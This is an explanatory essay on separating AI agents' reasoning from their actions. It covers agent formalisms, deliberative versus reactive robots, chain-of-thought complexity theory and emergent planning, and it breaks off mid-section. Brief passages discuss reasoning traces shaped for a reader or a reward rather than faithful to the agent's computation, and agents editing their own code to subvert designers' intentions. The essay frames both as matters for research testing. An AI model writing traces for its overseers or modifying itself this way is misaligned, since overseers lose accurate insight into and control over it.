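# Separating Thinking from Acting in AI Agents

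## What does it mean to separate an agent's thinking from its effects?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that may change them. It works in a loop of observing, choosing an action, carrying it out, and observing the result. A thermostat does this without any stage that people would call thinking. Many recent agents, especially those built on language models, have such a stage. Before acting, they draft a plan, recall relevant facts, work through what the plan would do, and look for mistakes. Designers usually assume that nothing in this stage changes the world, so an agent can consider a disastrous action and reject it, leaving everything as it was.

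Separating an agent's thinking from its effects is appealing because a mistake does little harm while it is still a draft. But the separation may not hold in a running system, because the agent thinks on somebody's computer, takes time to do it, and often leaves a written record that other people and programs can open.

### The agent loop and its vocabulary

The *environment* is everything outside the agent that its actions can change, including files, databases, people and other programs. The *environment state* is the condition of all of it at a given moment. A glossary in ICLR Blogposts (2026) applies Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook terms to agents that operate a computer. In the glossary, the environment includes the operating system, the browser and the applications, and an observation might be a screenshot.

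An *external action* is a step that can change the environment state, such as sending a message or deleting a file. An *internal step* is a step of planning, recall, simulation or checking that the designer intends to change only the agent's own state. The designer's intention doesn't determine what the step actually does when the system runs. A *deliberating agent* can take one or more internal steps before an external action. The *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next step, or the probabilities of its possible next steps, from what the agent has observed and remembers.

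Researchers usually model the loop as a Markov decision process (MDP). Hanna and Corrado (2025) give the standard definition in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* An MDP has a set of environment states, a set of actions, a function p that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, receives the reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state drawn from p. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now.

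In a plain MDP, the agent sees the state. Most agents see only part of it, and the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models that case. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a compact version, in which the environment is in a hidden state and the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on that state. One observation does not identify the state, so the best action depends on the whole history of observations and actions, or equivalently on the agent's *belief*, meaning the probability of each possible state given that history. Exact beliefs take too much computation in practice, so learning agents use a compressed summary of the history. An agent in a POMDP therefore needs some internal state even if it never plans.

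A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. A *language-model agent* runs such a model in a loop with tools, which are ordinary programs such as a search engine or a database client. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic gave a short definition at a workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). In a *tool call*, the model outputs a request to run a command, and the surrounding program runs it and appends the output to the prompt, the text from which the model continues (ByteByteGo, *How OpenAI Codex Works*). An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn before it returns control to the user (OpenAI, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

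A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes as internal steps before its answer or external action. Anthropic advises developers who evaluate tools to have the agent write its reasoning before each tool call, because that order may improve its performance. The same model writes both the reasoning and the tool call as text. The surrounding program distinguishes them by feeding the reasoning back into the prompt and executing the tool call, such as a deletion. To that extent, the separation between thinking and acting in a language-model agent is a property of ordinary software around the model.

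### An agent deletes some records

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove expired customer records from its database. The agent reads the request and the layout of the customer table, which has a column for the date each contract ends. It drafts a query to delete every row whose end date has passed. Before running the query, it predicts which rows would be deleted. The query would delete the records of former customers, as the company wants, but also those of customers who have renewed, because the company enters renewals in a separate table and doesn't update the old end date. The agent adds a condition that excludes customers with a current renewal, predicts the result again, and only then runs the query. The database returns the number of rows deleted, and the loop starts again with that observation.

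Drafting the query, predicting its result, finding the fault and correcting it were internal steps. Running the query was the only external action, so every row was still there until then, assuming nobody else was working on the table. If the agent had run its first draft, it would have deleted paying customers' records, and reflecting afterwards would not have restored them. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern, in which an agent uses its language model to simulate a candidate action, identifies defects and proposes fixes, repeating this if necessary before acting externally.

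The example doesn't specify how the agent predicts the rows. It could reason from the table layout already in its prompt. This way it touches nothing, but it may well be wrong because it hasn't looked at the data. It could instead send the database a read-only query that counts the matching rows. The count is more reliable and changes no customer records, but getting it requires a tool call to a live system.

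### The rule in the Auton framework

A recent and unusually explicit statement of the separation comes from engineers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, propose a standard file format for specifying agents and a runtime, the program that loads such a file and runs the agent. Their formal model is a POMDP with two additions, a memory M and a reasoning space Z. The external actions A include database changes, calls to other programs, file operations and messages. Z holds planning, reflection, self-checking and the forming of hypotheses. For every step z in Z they stipulate

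T(s' | s, z) = δ(s' − s),

where T is the probability that the environment is in state s' after the step, given that it was in state s before. For a set of separate states the right-hand side equals 1 if s' = s and 0 otherwise. In the records example, s is the database with the expired customers still in it and z is the agent's draft. The rule assigns probability 1 to finding the same database after the draft as before it. For an external action such as the deletion, T can put its weight on a different state.

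The policy has two corresponding parts. At each step the agent has a memory context m, which holds its earlier observations, reasoning traces and actions, plus anything retrieved from long-term storage. It first samples a reasoning trace z with probability π_reason(z | m), then an external action a with probability π_action(a | m, z). The agent may also sample several traces, compare them and choose a plan before it takes an external action. Cao and colleagues add that one language model can serve as both parts of the policy, in which case the runtime ensures that reasoning comes before action. Other components of the framework set a token budget for reasoning and restrict external actions to a permitted set.

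The paper proposes an architecture and reports no experiment. Cao and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind will take fewer impulsive actions than one that maps observations straight to actions, but they do not compare the two. The equation for T defines which steps belong in Z. If a step turns out to have changed the environment, the equation still holds, and the step was wrongly included in Z. An engineer who wants to rely on the equation has to check that each step their runtime treats as reasoning leaves the state unchanged.

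The rule also predates 2026. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a method for prompting language models to alternate reasoning with tool use, enlarged the agent's set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L is a thought. It does not affect the external environment and so brings back no observation; it only lengthens the context from which the model chooses its next step. *Beyond Policy Optimization* (2025) has a separate space of reasoning traces and a transition function that takes only a state and an action as inputs, so a trace cannot directly change the state. Liu, Wei and colleagues published *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* a month before Auton appeared in 2026, and revised it in September. They use nearly the same model as Auton, with the same product of a reasoning policy and an execution policy, and introduce it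 by objecting that standard approaches often conflate the agent's context with the environment state.

### Where the inside ends

The complaint is fair, because whether thinking changes the state depends on what counts as state. *Agent models* (2025) defines the state as the initial condition of the environment, the task, and all the text so far, including the model's own. Under this definition, every thought adds to the text and so changes the state, which makes the Auton rule false of every agent that writes anything down. The two formalisms could describe the same program without contradicting each other about what it does, but they count different things as state. For this reason, the definition of the environment state above excludes the agent's own context.

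Older software designs separated thinking from acting in other ways. For agents that represent their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) defines internal actions as those that modify the agent's beliefs, sometimes by adding "mental notes", and external actions as those linked to outside functions. Favier and De Loor (2011), in *From decision to action*, made a stricter separation. They designed agents for virtual-reality simulations, with perception and action in conventional code and the choice of action in a separate set of logical rules. The decision part "must not modify the agent or its environment", and only actions may have side effects. Each action declares its influence on the agent's properties (eating increases energy, running reduces danger), and the decision part uses those declarations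 to pick an action that suits the agent's current intention.

Favier and De Loor wanted to keep the logic free of side effects and to let an expert on, say, animal behaviour rewrite the rules without touching the programmer's code. Safety had little to do with it. Their separation is still stricter than Auton's, where every reasoning step updates the memory. Under a strict reading of their rule, an agent cannot even leave itself a note without acting.

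CoALA, a framework by Sumers and colleagues, sorts an agent's actions into four kinds. Three are internal. Reasoning updates working memory, which holds the information in use for the current decision. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, and learning writes to it. The fourth kind, grounding, is external and covers moving a robot, talking to people or other agents, and using websites and other programs.

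CoALA also separates planning from execution, but this division does not match the one between internal and external actions. During planning, the agent uses reasoning and retrieval to choose a grounding action or a learning action, which it then executes. A write to long-term memory is therefore both an internal action and a commitment. This seems right, because a write that leaves the environment unchanged can still do damage later by shaping what the agent does. Long-term memory in CoALA can include the agent's own code, and Sumers and colleagues warn that changes to that code can introduce bugs or allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

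The CoALA paper also discusses where a digital agent ends and its environment begins, which is hard to decide because the agent has no body. One of its tests is whether the agent controls the thing in question. Other people can edit the live Wikipedia at any time, so it is part of the environment, while an offline copy that only the agent may write to can count as memory. Similarly, the paper treats running code on an internal virtual machine as reasoning and running it on an external machine as grounding. In the records example, the agent could therefore also predict which rows its command would delete by running the draft on a private copy of the customer table. By the CoALA test, that deletion is an internal step, while running exactly the same command on the company's own table is an external action.

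### Four claims that can fail separately

For the Auton rule and its two-part policy to describe a working agent, four things have to be true of it:

- Internal steps leave the environment state alone.
- The environment waits while the agent takes them.
- The external action depends on them.
- Nobody outside the agent responds to them.

The equation for T contains all of these claims except that the action depends on the thinking, which belongs to the policy. Putting them in one equation is tidy, but it hides that some can be true when others are false. A self-driving car can plan without disturbing anything on the road, but traffic keeps moving while it plans. An agent on a sealed machine, with the clock stopped and no one watching, can still take actions that don't depend on its reasoning.

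Most people who speak of this separation mean that an agent's internal steps leave the environment unchanged. In serious cases, whether that is true depends on which tools, files and memory stores the runtime lets the agent use while it is supposedly only thinking. An agent that checks its draft with a read-only query on the live database has already sent something out, and one that saves its notes in a shared folder has changed a file that others use. Even reasoning that only produces text can affect the environment. Cao and colleagues count server load as part of the environment state, and they also write that reasoning consumes computing resources. If the model runs on one of the servers whose load counts, its reasoning changes the environment, though this will rarely matter.

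The equation assumes both that thinking doesn't change the environment and that nothing else changes it while the agent thinks. The second assumption is easy to miss. Suppose that customers renew their contracts at all hours, and write q(s' | s) for the probability that the database passes from s to s' in the time one internal step takes. Then the true T(s' | s, z) equals q(s' | s) whatever z contains, so the equation is false even though the thinking has no influence on the database. How much harm follows depends on the action. If the agent's final query checks for a current renewal when it runs, a late renewal is safe. If the agent instead deletes customers by number from a list it has already drawn up, it will delete someone who renewed while it was rereading the list.

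An agent's environment can change while the agent is thinking. Hanna and Corrado, whose own model adds thoughts to an MDP, accept that assuming a constant environment may be reasonable for writing text or playing board games but is problematic for autonomous driving. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* treats reasoning before any interaction as a common simplification, since an agent can seldom think "while the world waits". Favier and De Loor saw the same problem in their simulations, where values could go out of date before a slow chain of inference finished. They therefore wanted the decision part to run alongside the actions and look up each value when it needed it. The quantity to measure is how fast the environment changes relative to how fast the agent can reason.

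The two-part policy ensures that the reasoning trace comes first and is available when the agent chooses an action, but not that the trace affects the choice. Cao and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that "by construction, the action is informed by the reasoning trace". By the chain rule of probability, any joint probability over traces and actions, π(z, a | m), can be written as π(z | m) · π(a | m, z), whatever agent produces them. This includes an agent for which π(a | m, z) = π(a | m) for every z, which writes out its reasoning and then does exactly what it would have done without it. Whether the trace makes a difference depends on the trained model, and testing this requires changing the trace and seeing whether the action changes too. In the records example, the agent may have settled on the correct query before it wrote anything about renewals. Its account of finding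 the error would then be a poor guide to what it will do with the next table.

The remaining claim, that nobody outside responds, can fail when someone reads the agent's thoughts. Suppose the database administrator watches the agent's log, sees the first faulty draft and withdraws the agent's access. The agent's situation has changed even though it sent no command to the database. Yao and colleagues count it among ReAct's advantages that people can inspect the trace and steer the agent by editing its thoughts as it works. In Auton, the trace can affect training even when no person reads it. The reward function takes z as an input alongside the state and the action, so that training can penalise long or repetitive reasoning, and separate models may grade the individual steps. A trace that earns reward or provokes a response is partly a message, and an agent whose training covers its traces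 can gain from what it writes there, apart from any help the writing gives with the task. Researchers can test the claim by comparing what a model writes, and what it then does, with and without a reader for its traces.

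## How does an agent that deliberates differ from one that reacts?

A *reactive policy* goes from observation to external action with no separate internal steps, while a deliberating agent can take such steps before it acts. An observer who sees only an agent's inputs and outputs may be unable to tell which kind it is. Suppose somebody had worked out in advance which query the records agent would end up running for every possible state of the customer database. A program that looked up the state and sent the stored query would delete the same rows without drafting or checking anything.

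### A table that copies the agent

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe any agent from the outside by its *agent function*, which maps the history of everything the agent has perceived so far to the action it takes now. The *agent program* is what runs inside the agent. It has its own internal state, and many programs can have the same function. The function's output can be a null action, for instance while the agent is still thinking, so the function also includes the agent's pauses.

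We can write the function as a table with one row for each history. If the agent has a finite life and finitely many possible observations, the table is finite. A program that only looks up rows will then reproduce all the agent's actions and pauses. If the agent chooses at random, the rows can hold probabilities. So outward behaviour alone never proves that an agent deliberates. In a related result, Hanna and Corrado find that an optimal policy never includes thinking in their MDP with added thoughts.

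The objection is correct, but the table has to be stored and filled in. If an agent responds only to its current observation, which consists of 30 yes-or-no readings, its table has 2³⁰ rows, or 1,073,741,824. With sixteen actions to choose from, each row takes four bits and the whole table takes about half a gigabyte, which fits on a phone. Ten more readings multiply the number of rows by 1,024. At 100 readings there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, and a machine that filled in a million rows a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. An agent with memory needs a much larger table. If its action depends on the last ten observations of 30 readings each, the table has 2³⁰⁰ rows, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

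Most useful tables can be shortened by replacing rows with rules. For example, "stop if the bumper is pressed" covers half the rows at once. Whether a reactive copy of a deliberating agent is practical therefore depends on how far its table can be compressed. Roboticists argued about this in the late 1980s.

### Robots that planned first

The research institute SRI worked on a mobile robot nicknamed Shakey from 1966 to 1972. Shakey could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects, as Nilsson records in *Shakey The Robot* (1984). For each task, a program called STRIPS produced a sequence of preprogrammed actions, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised their execution (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe this as the usual arrangement of the time. The planner worked out the entire course of action before the robot moved, to make sure that the sequence would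 reach the goal.

*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) calls the deliberative pattern sense-model-plan-act. The robot built a model of its surroundings, and a planner then worked from the model alone. Shakey and its successors were extremely slow, even with the largest computers available and in mostly static rooms that their builders had partly prepared for them. In some of Shakey's experiments, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, perhaps once in a run of many hours, and the robot noticed later if the change mattered to its task. Stanford's CART robot lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

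According to Brooks, most of this processing time went into perception and building the model, and relatively little into planning. So although critics have used the slowness as an argument against deliberation, his evidence is a stronger argument against making a robot build a full model of the world before it can act.

From about 1984, Brooks and several others built agents that did not rely on complete internal models of the world. Brooks argued that such models were impossible to obtain and that competent action didn't need them, since most of what people do all day is routine. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) described a program that played a video game and engaged in "complex, apparently planful activity" without an explicit model of its world. They accepted that people often make and follow plans, but claimed that people also decide what to do from moment to moment, and that this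 comes before any planning ahead. Some versions of the idea went further and treated planning and representation as irrelevant to everyday activity, a view that Vera and Simon (1993) later disputed in *Situated Action*.

### Universal plans and the size of the table

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers kept the planner but ran it before the robot started. A classical planner takes an initial state and a goal and returns one sequence of actions. Schoppers's planner takes only the goal and returns a "universal plan", which specifies a reaction for each anticipated situation because the course of events can't be known in advance. In his example, a baby wanders among the blocks that a robot is stacking and sometimes knocks them over. A fixed sequence fails the first time this happens, but a universal plan also has a reaction for the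 new arrangement.

Two years later, Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that such plans are too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, meaning actions the agent can execute immediately, so a plan can't include "Think about your situation". He then compared the number of possible plans with the number of circuits that could encode them.

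An agent with *n* independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. If it can switch on any combination of *a* primitive actions, it has 2ᵃ possible responses to each situation, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans. A circuit of *g* two-input gates has 16 possible types for each gate and 2g + a connections, each from one of g + n sources, so there are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)^(2g+a) circuits. For most plans to have a circuit, there must be about as many circuits as plans, which forces *g* to grow nearly as fast as 2ⁿ. With a single yes-or-no action, a typical plan needs about 20 million gates for 30 sensors and about 7 × 10²⁷ for 100. Allowing slightly inexact movements doesn't help, because these figures already assume that the circuit only decides whether to act.

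Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements, and the plan's table needs an action for each one. He also returned to the example of the baby who moves the blocks. When the baby moves the same block a second time, a person is likely to try something new, such as carrying both blocks together or shutting the baby in the bathroom. The sensible choice depends on where the baby is, whose baby it is, and much else, so Ginsberg saw no reason to expect that the table could be compressed.

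Ginsberg accepted that an approximate table would do for a video game and that planning ahead for all reasonably likely contingencies was practical. Nils Nilsson had suggested letting some entries read "plan". Ginsberg replied that the table would then only store plans made earlier, and the planner would do the real work. He proposed the ability to improve performance by applying more mental effort as the mark of cognitive behaviour, and such a table lacks this ability on its own.

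### The replies

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions of any kind, so it would also rule out vision, because an arbitrary function of the pixels in an image needs an exponentially large circuit. But the functions that matter for seeing and acting have structure that a designer can exploit.

Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of blocks, in a day. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its central circuit has 152 gates and directs a visual system that keeps a handful of markers on the scene. To find where the model stack begins, Blockhead puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table, moves it back up one block, and then jumps it to the right until there is nothing further right. It reads the letter there, puts a second marker on another block with that letter,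 and moves a third marker up to check whether anything is on top of that block. If so, it moves the top block to the table and checks again. It never represents which blocks are in the way or how the remaining blocks are arranged, so it doesn't distinguish between most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

Blockhead answers the fruitcake challenge with 152 gates, but that count leaves out the work done by its visual system, which reads the simulated blocks directly instead of processing images and can find a block by its letter in one operation. Blockhead is also an odd example of acting without thinking, because some of its steps change nothing in the blocks world. For instance, it moves a marker up a heap, which takes longer when the heap is taller. These are internal steps by the definitions used here, so Blockhead is a deliberating agent, though it has no plan and no world model. Chapman might have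 accepted that label. He called it a misapprehension that Pengi is reactive, since Pengi keeps state in its visual system and so doesn't always respond in the same way to the same readings.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) accepts the description of Schoppers's plans as caches, which use more memory so that the agent can respond sooner. He considered both extremes of this trade between space and time undesirable, but defended using more space. Ginsberg's estimate of plan size had assumed that sensors are independent of one another, and *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) showed how far off this assumption can be. A world of N blocks has roughly Nᴺ states, but the universal plans for it grow only as N³, because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if some block x is on the block you need, move x" covers every block that x might be.

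In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg found some common ground in distinguishing pure reactive plans, which give an action for every situation, from caches, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Neither counting all possible functions nor success on a toy blocks problem could settle whether real tasks have small universal plans.

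The dispute lacked a theorem until 1996, when Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* proved that universal plans cannot be small, fast and complete for every planning problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse. A plan is small if storing and running it takes an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and fast if the time to produce each action has a similar bound. It is complete if an agent that follows it from any state where the goal is reachable will get there in finitely many steps.

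The proof encodes logical formulas in the starting state of a planning problem. For each number n of true-or-false variables, Jonsson and Backstrom construct a problem whose goal can be reached exactly when the encoded formula can be made true, and then within 8n³ + 2n actions. Anyone with a small, fast and complete universal plan could follow it for that many steps to learn whether the formula can be made true. This would solve a famously hard class of problems quickly, with one stored plan for each n. Karp and Lipton showed in 1982 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if this were possible.

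The construction is easy if it doesn't have to be both small and fast. An exponentially large decision tree can choose each action quickly, because its depth is only the number of facts that describe a state. A planner of constant size can instead compute the shortest plan afresh at every step and output only its first action, which takes little memory but possibly exponential time. The tree is effectively a table, and the planner is a deliberating agent. The theorem therefore adds a size requirement to the table-copy argument. If the conjecture holds, a copy must be enormous to match the deliberating agent on some problems.

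This doesn't rule out Blockhead, because stacking blocks is an easy planning problem when any number of moves is allowed, and Blockhead doesn't try to find the shortest sequence. According to Jonsson and Backstrom, Selman had already shown in 1994 that small universal plans that always find the shortest sequence are unlikely to exist, even in the blocks world.

Ginsberg noticed that his counting argument seems to rule out planning too, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He could offer only the intuition that people manage to work out what to do. A better answer is that extra thinking helps an agent when the rule for choosing actions is short to state but slow to apply, as in chess, where the rules fit on a page but the best move can take hours to find. Extra thinking doesn't help an agent match an arbitrary table, because there are at most 2ˢ programs of s bits,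 however long they run.

### Deliberation that leaves commitments behind

The planner in the proof starts from nothing before every action. People usually don't, because they already have intentions that guide them, and the philosopher Michael Bratman made this central to his account of intention. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013), a 1991 conference paper that went online much later, builds on his view that an intention is a plan the agent has committed to. Intentions give the agent more to deliberate about, since an agent that intends to be in Sydney on Friday has to choose a flight. They also limit deliberation, because the agent can now disregard any Friday appointment in Melbourne.

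Agents of this kind are called belief-desire-intention, or BDI, agents. Rao and Georgeff represent what the agent believes is possible as a set of branching trees of future events, each with a probability. The agent first prunes the trees to the branches it considers worth pursuing, then to those it judges best, which become its intentions. In their example, Phil, a member of the House of Representatives, believes he could retire, but this option drops out at the first pruning because he has no wish to do it. He is sure to keep his House seat if he stands again, and values that at 200. He values winning a Senate seat at 300, and standing for the Senate and losing at 100. If p is his chance of winning, he should stand for the Senate when 300p + 100(1 − p) > 200, which means p must be above one half. He can hold an opinion poll first, and thinks it 42% likely that the poll will favour the move.

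Once Phil has intentions, he doesn't need to search the whole tree again at every step, but he can also hold on to an outdated plan. Rao and Georgeff therefore consider it essential for an agent in a changing world to balance keeping its intentions with reconsidering them. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, gave a mobile robot explicit beliefs, desires and intentions that its reasoning system could work on directly. Schoppers also invented universal plans, which he published the same year.

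Commitment also affects which table could copy the agent, because a BDI agent may act today on an intention it formed yesterday that isn't evident from today's observation. A table indexed only by the current observation therefore can't reproduce the agent's behavior. One indexed by whole histories can, but it needs the storage worked out above, while the agent stores only the intention.

### Fixed depth and written steps

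The same trade between space and time appears in language models. Most of them are *transformers*, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer processes the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of serial computation to choose its next token, whether the question is simple addition or a difficult chess position. In this respect a single pass resembles Ginsberg's circuit. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can read it and start from there. A reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 passes in a row.

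Keeping track of five objects while somebody rearranges them shows the difference. If the objects start as A B C D E, swapping the first two gives B A C D E, moving the last to the front then gives E B A C D, and reversing the first three gives A B E C D. Each instruction is a *permutation*, and the task is to compose a long list of them. Five objects have 120 arrangements and there are 120 possible instructions, so a table of 14,400 entries gives the next arrangement in every case. An agent that writes down each arrangement can reuse that table for a list of any length. An agent that answers in one lookup would need a table with a row for every possible list, which for 30 instructions means 120³⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁶².

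A third option is for the network to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,000 instructions. But longer lists still need more rounds, and a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Complexity theory makes this precise by sorting problems according to the circuits that can solve them as the input grows. Four classes matter here, each containing the one before:

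- AC⁰ has the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates solve in a fixed number of layers, with a number of gates bounded by a power of the input length.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1, which makes counting possible.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length.
- P has every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of the input length.

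AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰, and TC⁰ is widely conjectured to be smaller than NC¹. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so this problem lies outside TC⁰ if the conjecture is true. Composing permutations of only four objects is known to be in TC⁰.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), studied idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length n. In these transformers, attention, the operation by which one token draws on others, averages equally over the highest-scoring tokens. If such a transformer has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. It gains little from generating a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n. If the number is proportional to n, and the usual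 normalisation step is slightly generalised, it can simulate any finite-state machine. That is enough for the permutation problem, which needs a machine with one state for each of the 120 arrangements. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues, assumes less precision: its transformers have a fixed number of layers and use a fixed number of bits for each number. Without intermediate tokens, they can solve only problems in AC⁰. With T intermediate tokens, and internal vectors whose length grows as log n, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. The model writes the value of one gate with each token and looks back at the values that the gate takes as inputs. The construction may use a different transformer for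 each input length. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on permutation composition and other serial problems, and found that writing out the steps greatly raised accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

Li's theorem measures a reasoning trace in gates, the same unit Ginsberg used for universal plans. By spreading a computation over time, an agent can avoid needing a much deeper network.

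The theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may not find that setting. They also concern problems that grow without limit, so they do not rule out that a particular deep model can compose 30 permutations in a single pass. A fixed stack of layers may be enough for most everyday questions.

### Planning inside a reactive network

A network that maps observations to moves can show a sign of deliberation even if nobody has given it a planner. Arthur Guez, Mehdi Mirza and colleagues, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), trained a network by reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no search procedure and no component designed to predict what a move would do. It was *recurrent*, meaning it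 carried an internal state from one step to the next, and it passed that state through its layers several times before each move. It became very good at levels it had never seen. It also met Ginsberg's criterion for cognitive behaviour, which is that an agent does better when given more time, because it solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start.

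Better results after a pause suggest planning, but they don't show what the network does during the pause. Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues looked inside the same kind of network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the player would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes that the network extended and corrected over successive passes, in a way that resembled a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent's behaviour changed to match. This test matters because a classifier can find information in a network that the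 network never uses. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra steps.

These results come from one puzzle and one architecture, whose built-in repetition suits planning. Still, they show that knowing an engineer designed a program without separate internal steps isn't enough to tell whether the program plans.

Training can also work in the other direction, turning slow search into a fast response. Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), took ten million games and used Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead, to evaluate the possible moves. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations. During play, the transformer scores the legal moves and picks the best without searching further ahead. It reached a blitz rating of 2895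 against people on the site Lichess. Like Schoppers's cache, it relies on planning done in advance, but it also plays well in positions that were never stored. Because its input is the current board without the moves that led there, it can't detect when a repeated position is about to make the game a draw.

### What is left of the distinction

The two kinds of agent differ partly in when they compute. Most of the chess network's computation took place before the game, on other machines. A deliberating agent does some of its computation after it has seen the situation, which is useful when nobody prepared for that situation, as when the baby moves the same block again.

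The more useful test is probably whether an agent can vary its amount of computation with the problem, though the results don't always match the labels "deliberative" and "reactive". The chess network does the same amount of work to score each move, whether the position is a simple recapture or a deep endgame. Blockhead looks for longer when the heap is taller. The Sokoban network makes the same number of passes before every move, but it can gain extra passes by waiting, which does little harm in a puzzle where nothing else moves. A language model can write ten tokens before one action and ten thousand before another.

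How easily people can inspect an agent's computation is a separate question. Anyone can read a row of a lookup table, but the row lists an action without a reason. Bush and colleagues had to train classifiers before they could see the Sokoban plans. A reasoning trace is much easier to read than either because it is ordinary text. But a transformer computes in its layers as well as in the text it writes, so the trace may not show all of its thinking.

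## Why would an agent learn to think if thinking earns nothing?

A language model can learn to write long reasoning traces even when its training rewards only the final answer. In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it trained partly by *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which the agent doesn't use a model of the environment to predict what its actions will do. The model attempts mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the outputs that led to correct answers more likely. R1 learned to write out long reasoning before it answered. This is odd because a thought changes nothing outside the model, earns no reward, and delays the answer that can earn one. Hanna and Corrado try to explain when reward alone would lead an agent to think.

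### An MDP with thoughts

Their *thought MDP* adds three parts to an ordinary MDP:

- a set of thought states, T;
- a set of thought actions, C;
- a thought transition function, p_T, which gives the probability of each next thought state from the current environment state, thought state and thought action.

In the records example, the environment state s is the customer database and the thought state τ is the agent's notes. Adding "check for renewals" to the notes is a thought action. At each step, the agent sees both s and τ and takes either an external action or a thought action. An external action works as in an ordinary MDP and leaves τ unchanged. A thought action changes τ, leaves s unchanged, and earns a reward of 0. The value v(s, τ) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent follows its current policy.

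Since the policy takes τ as an input, each thought state has its own sub-policy, or complete way of acting, and thinking lets the agent switch between them. Thoughts have no other use in this model. The agent already sees the whole environment state, so it doesn't need thoughts as memory.

To fit language models into this scheme, Hanna and Corrado count a token as an external action if it affects how the response is graded, and as a thought action otherwise. R1 writes its reasoning between two special markers, and the checker ignores that text, so it counts as thought. The fit isn't perfect, because DeepSeek also gave R1 some reward for opening and closing the reasoning block properly.

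### What the model assumes

The theorems assume that each thought action leads to exactly one next thought state, as when a chosen token is added to the end of a text. They also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, and that each thought is discounted as much as an external action. If k thoughts take as long as one external action, a designer could instead apply a discount of γ^(1/k) to each thought. Some positive reward must also be reachable from every state. Otherwise, in some states no action would lead to reward, and the agent would have no reason to prefer acting to thinking.

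Finally, rewards must not be negative. Suppose the only external action gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, acting at once is worth −1, acting after one thought is worth −0.9, acting after ten thoughts is worth about −0.35, and thinking forever is worth 0. An agent that maximises discounted reward would therefore think forever to avoid the penalty, even though thinking would not lead it to a better action.

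### Why an optimal policy never thinks

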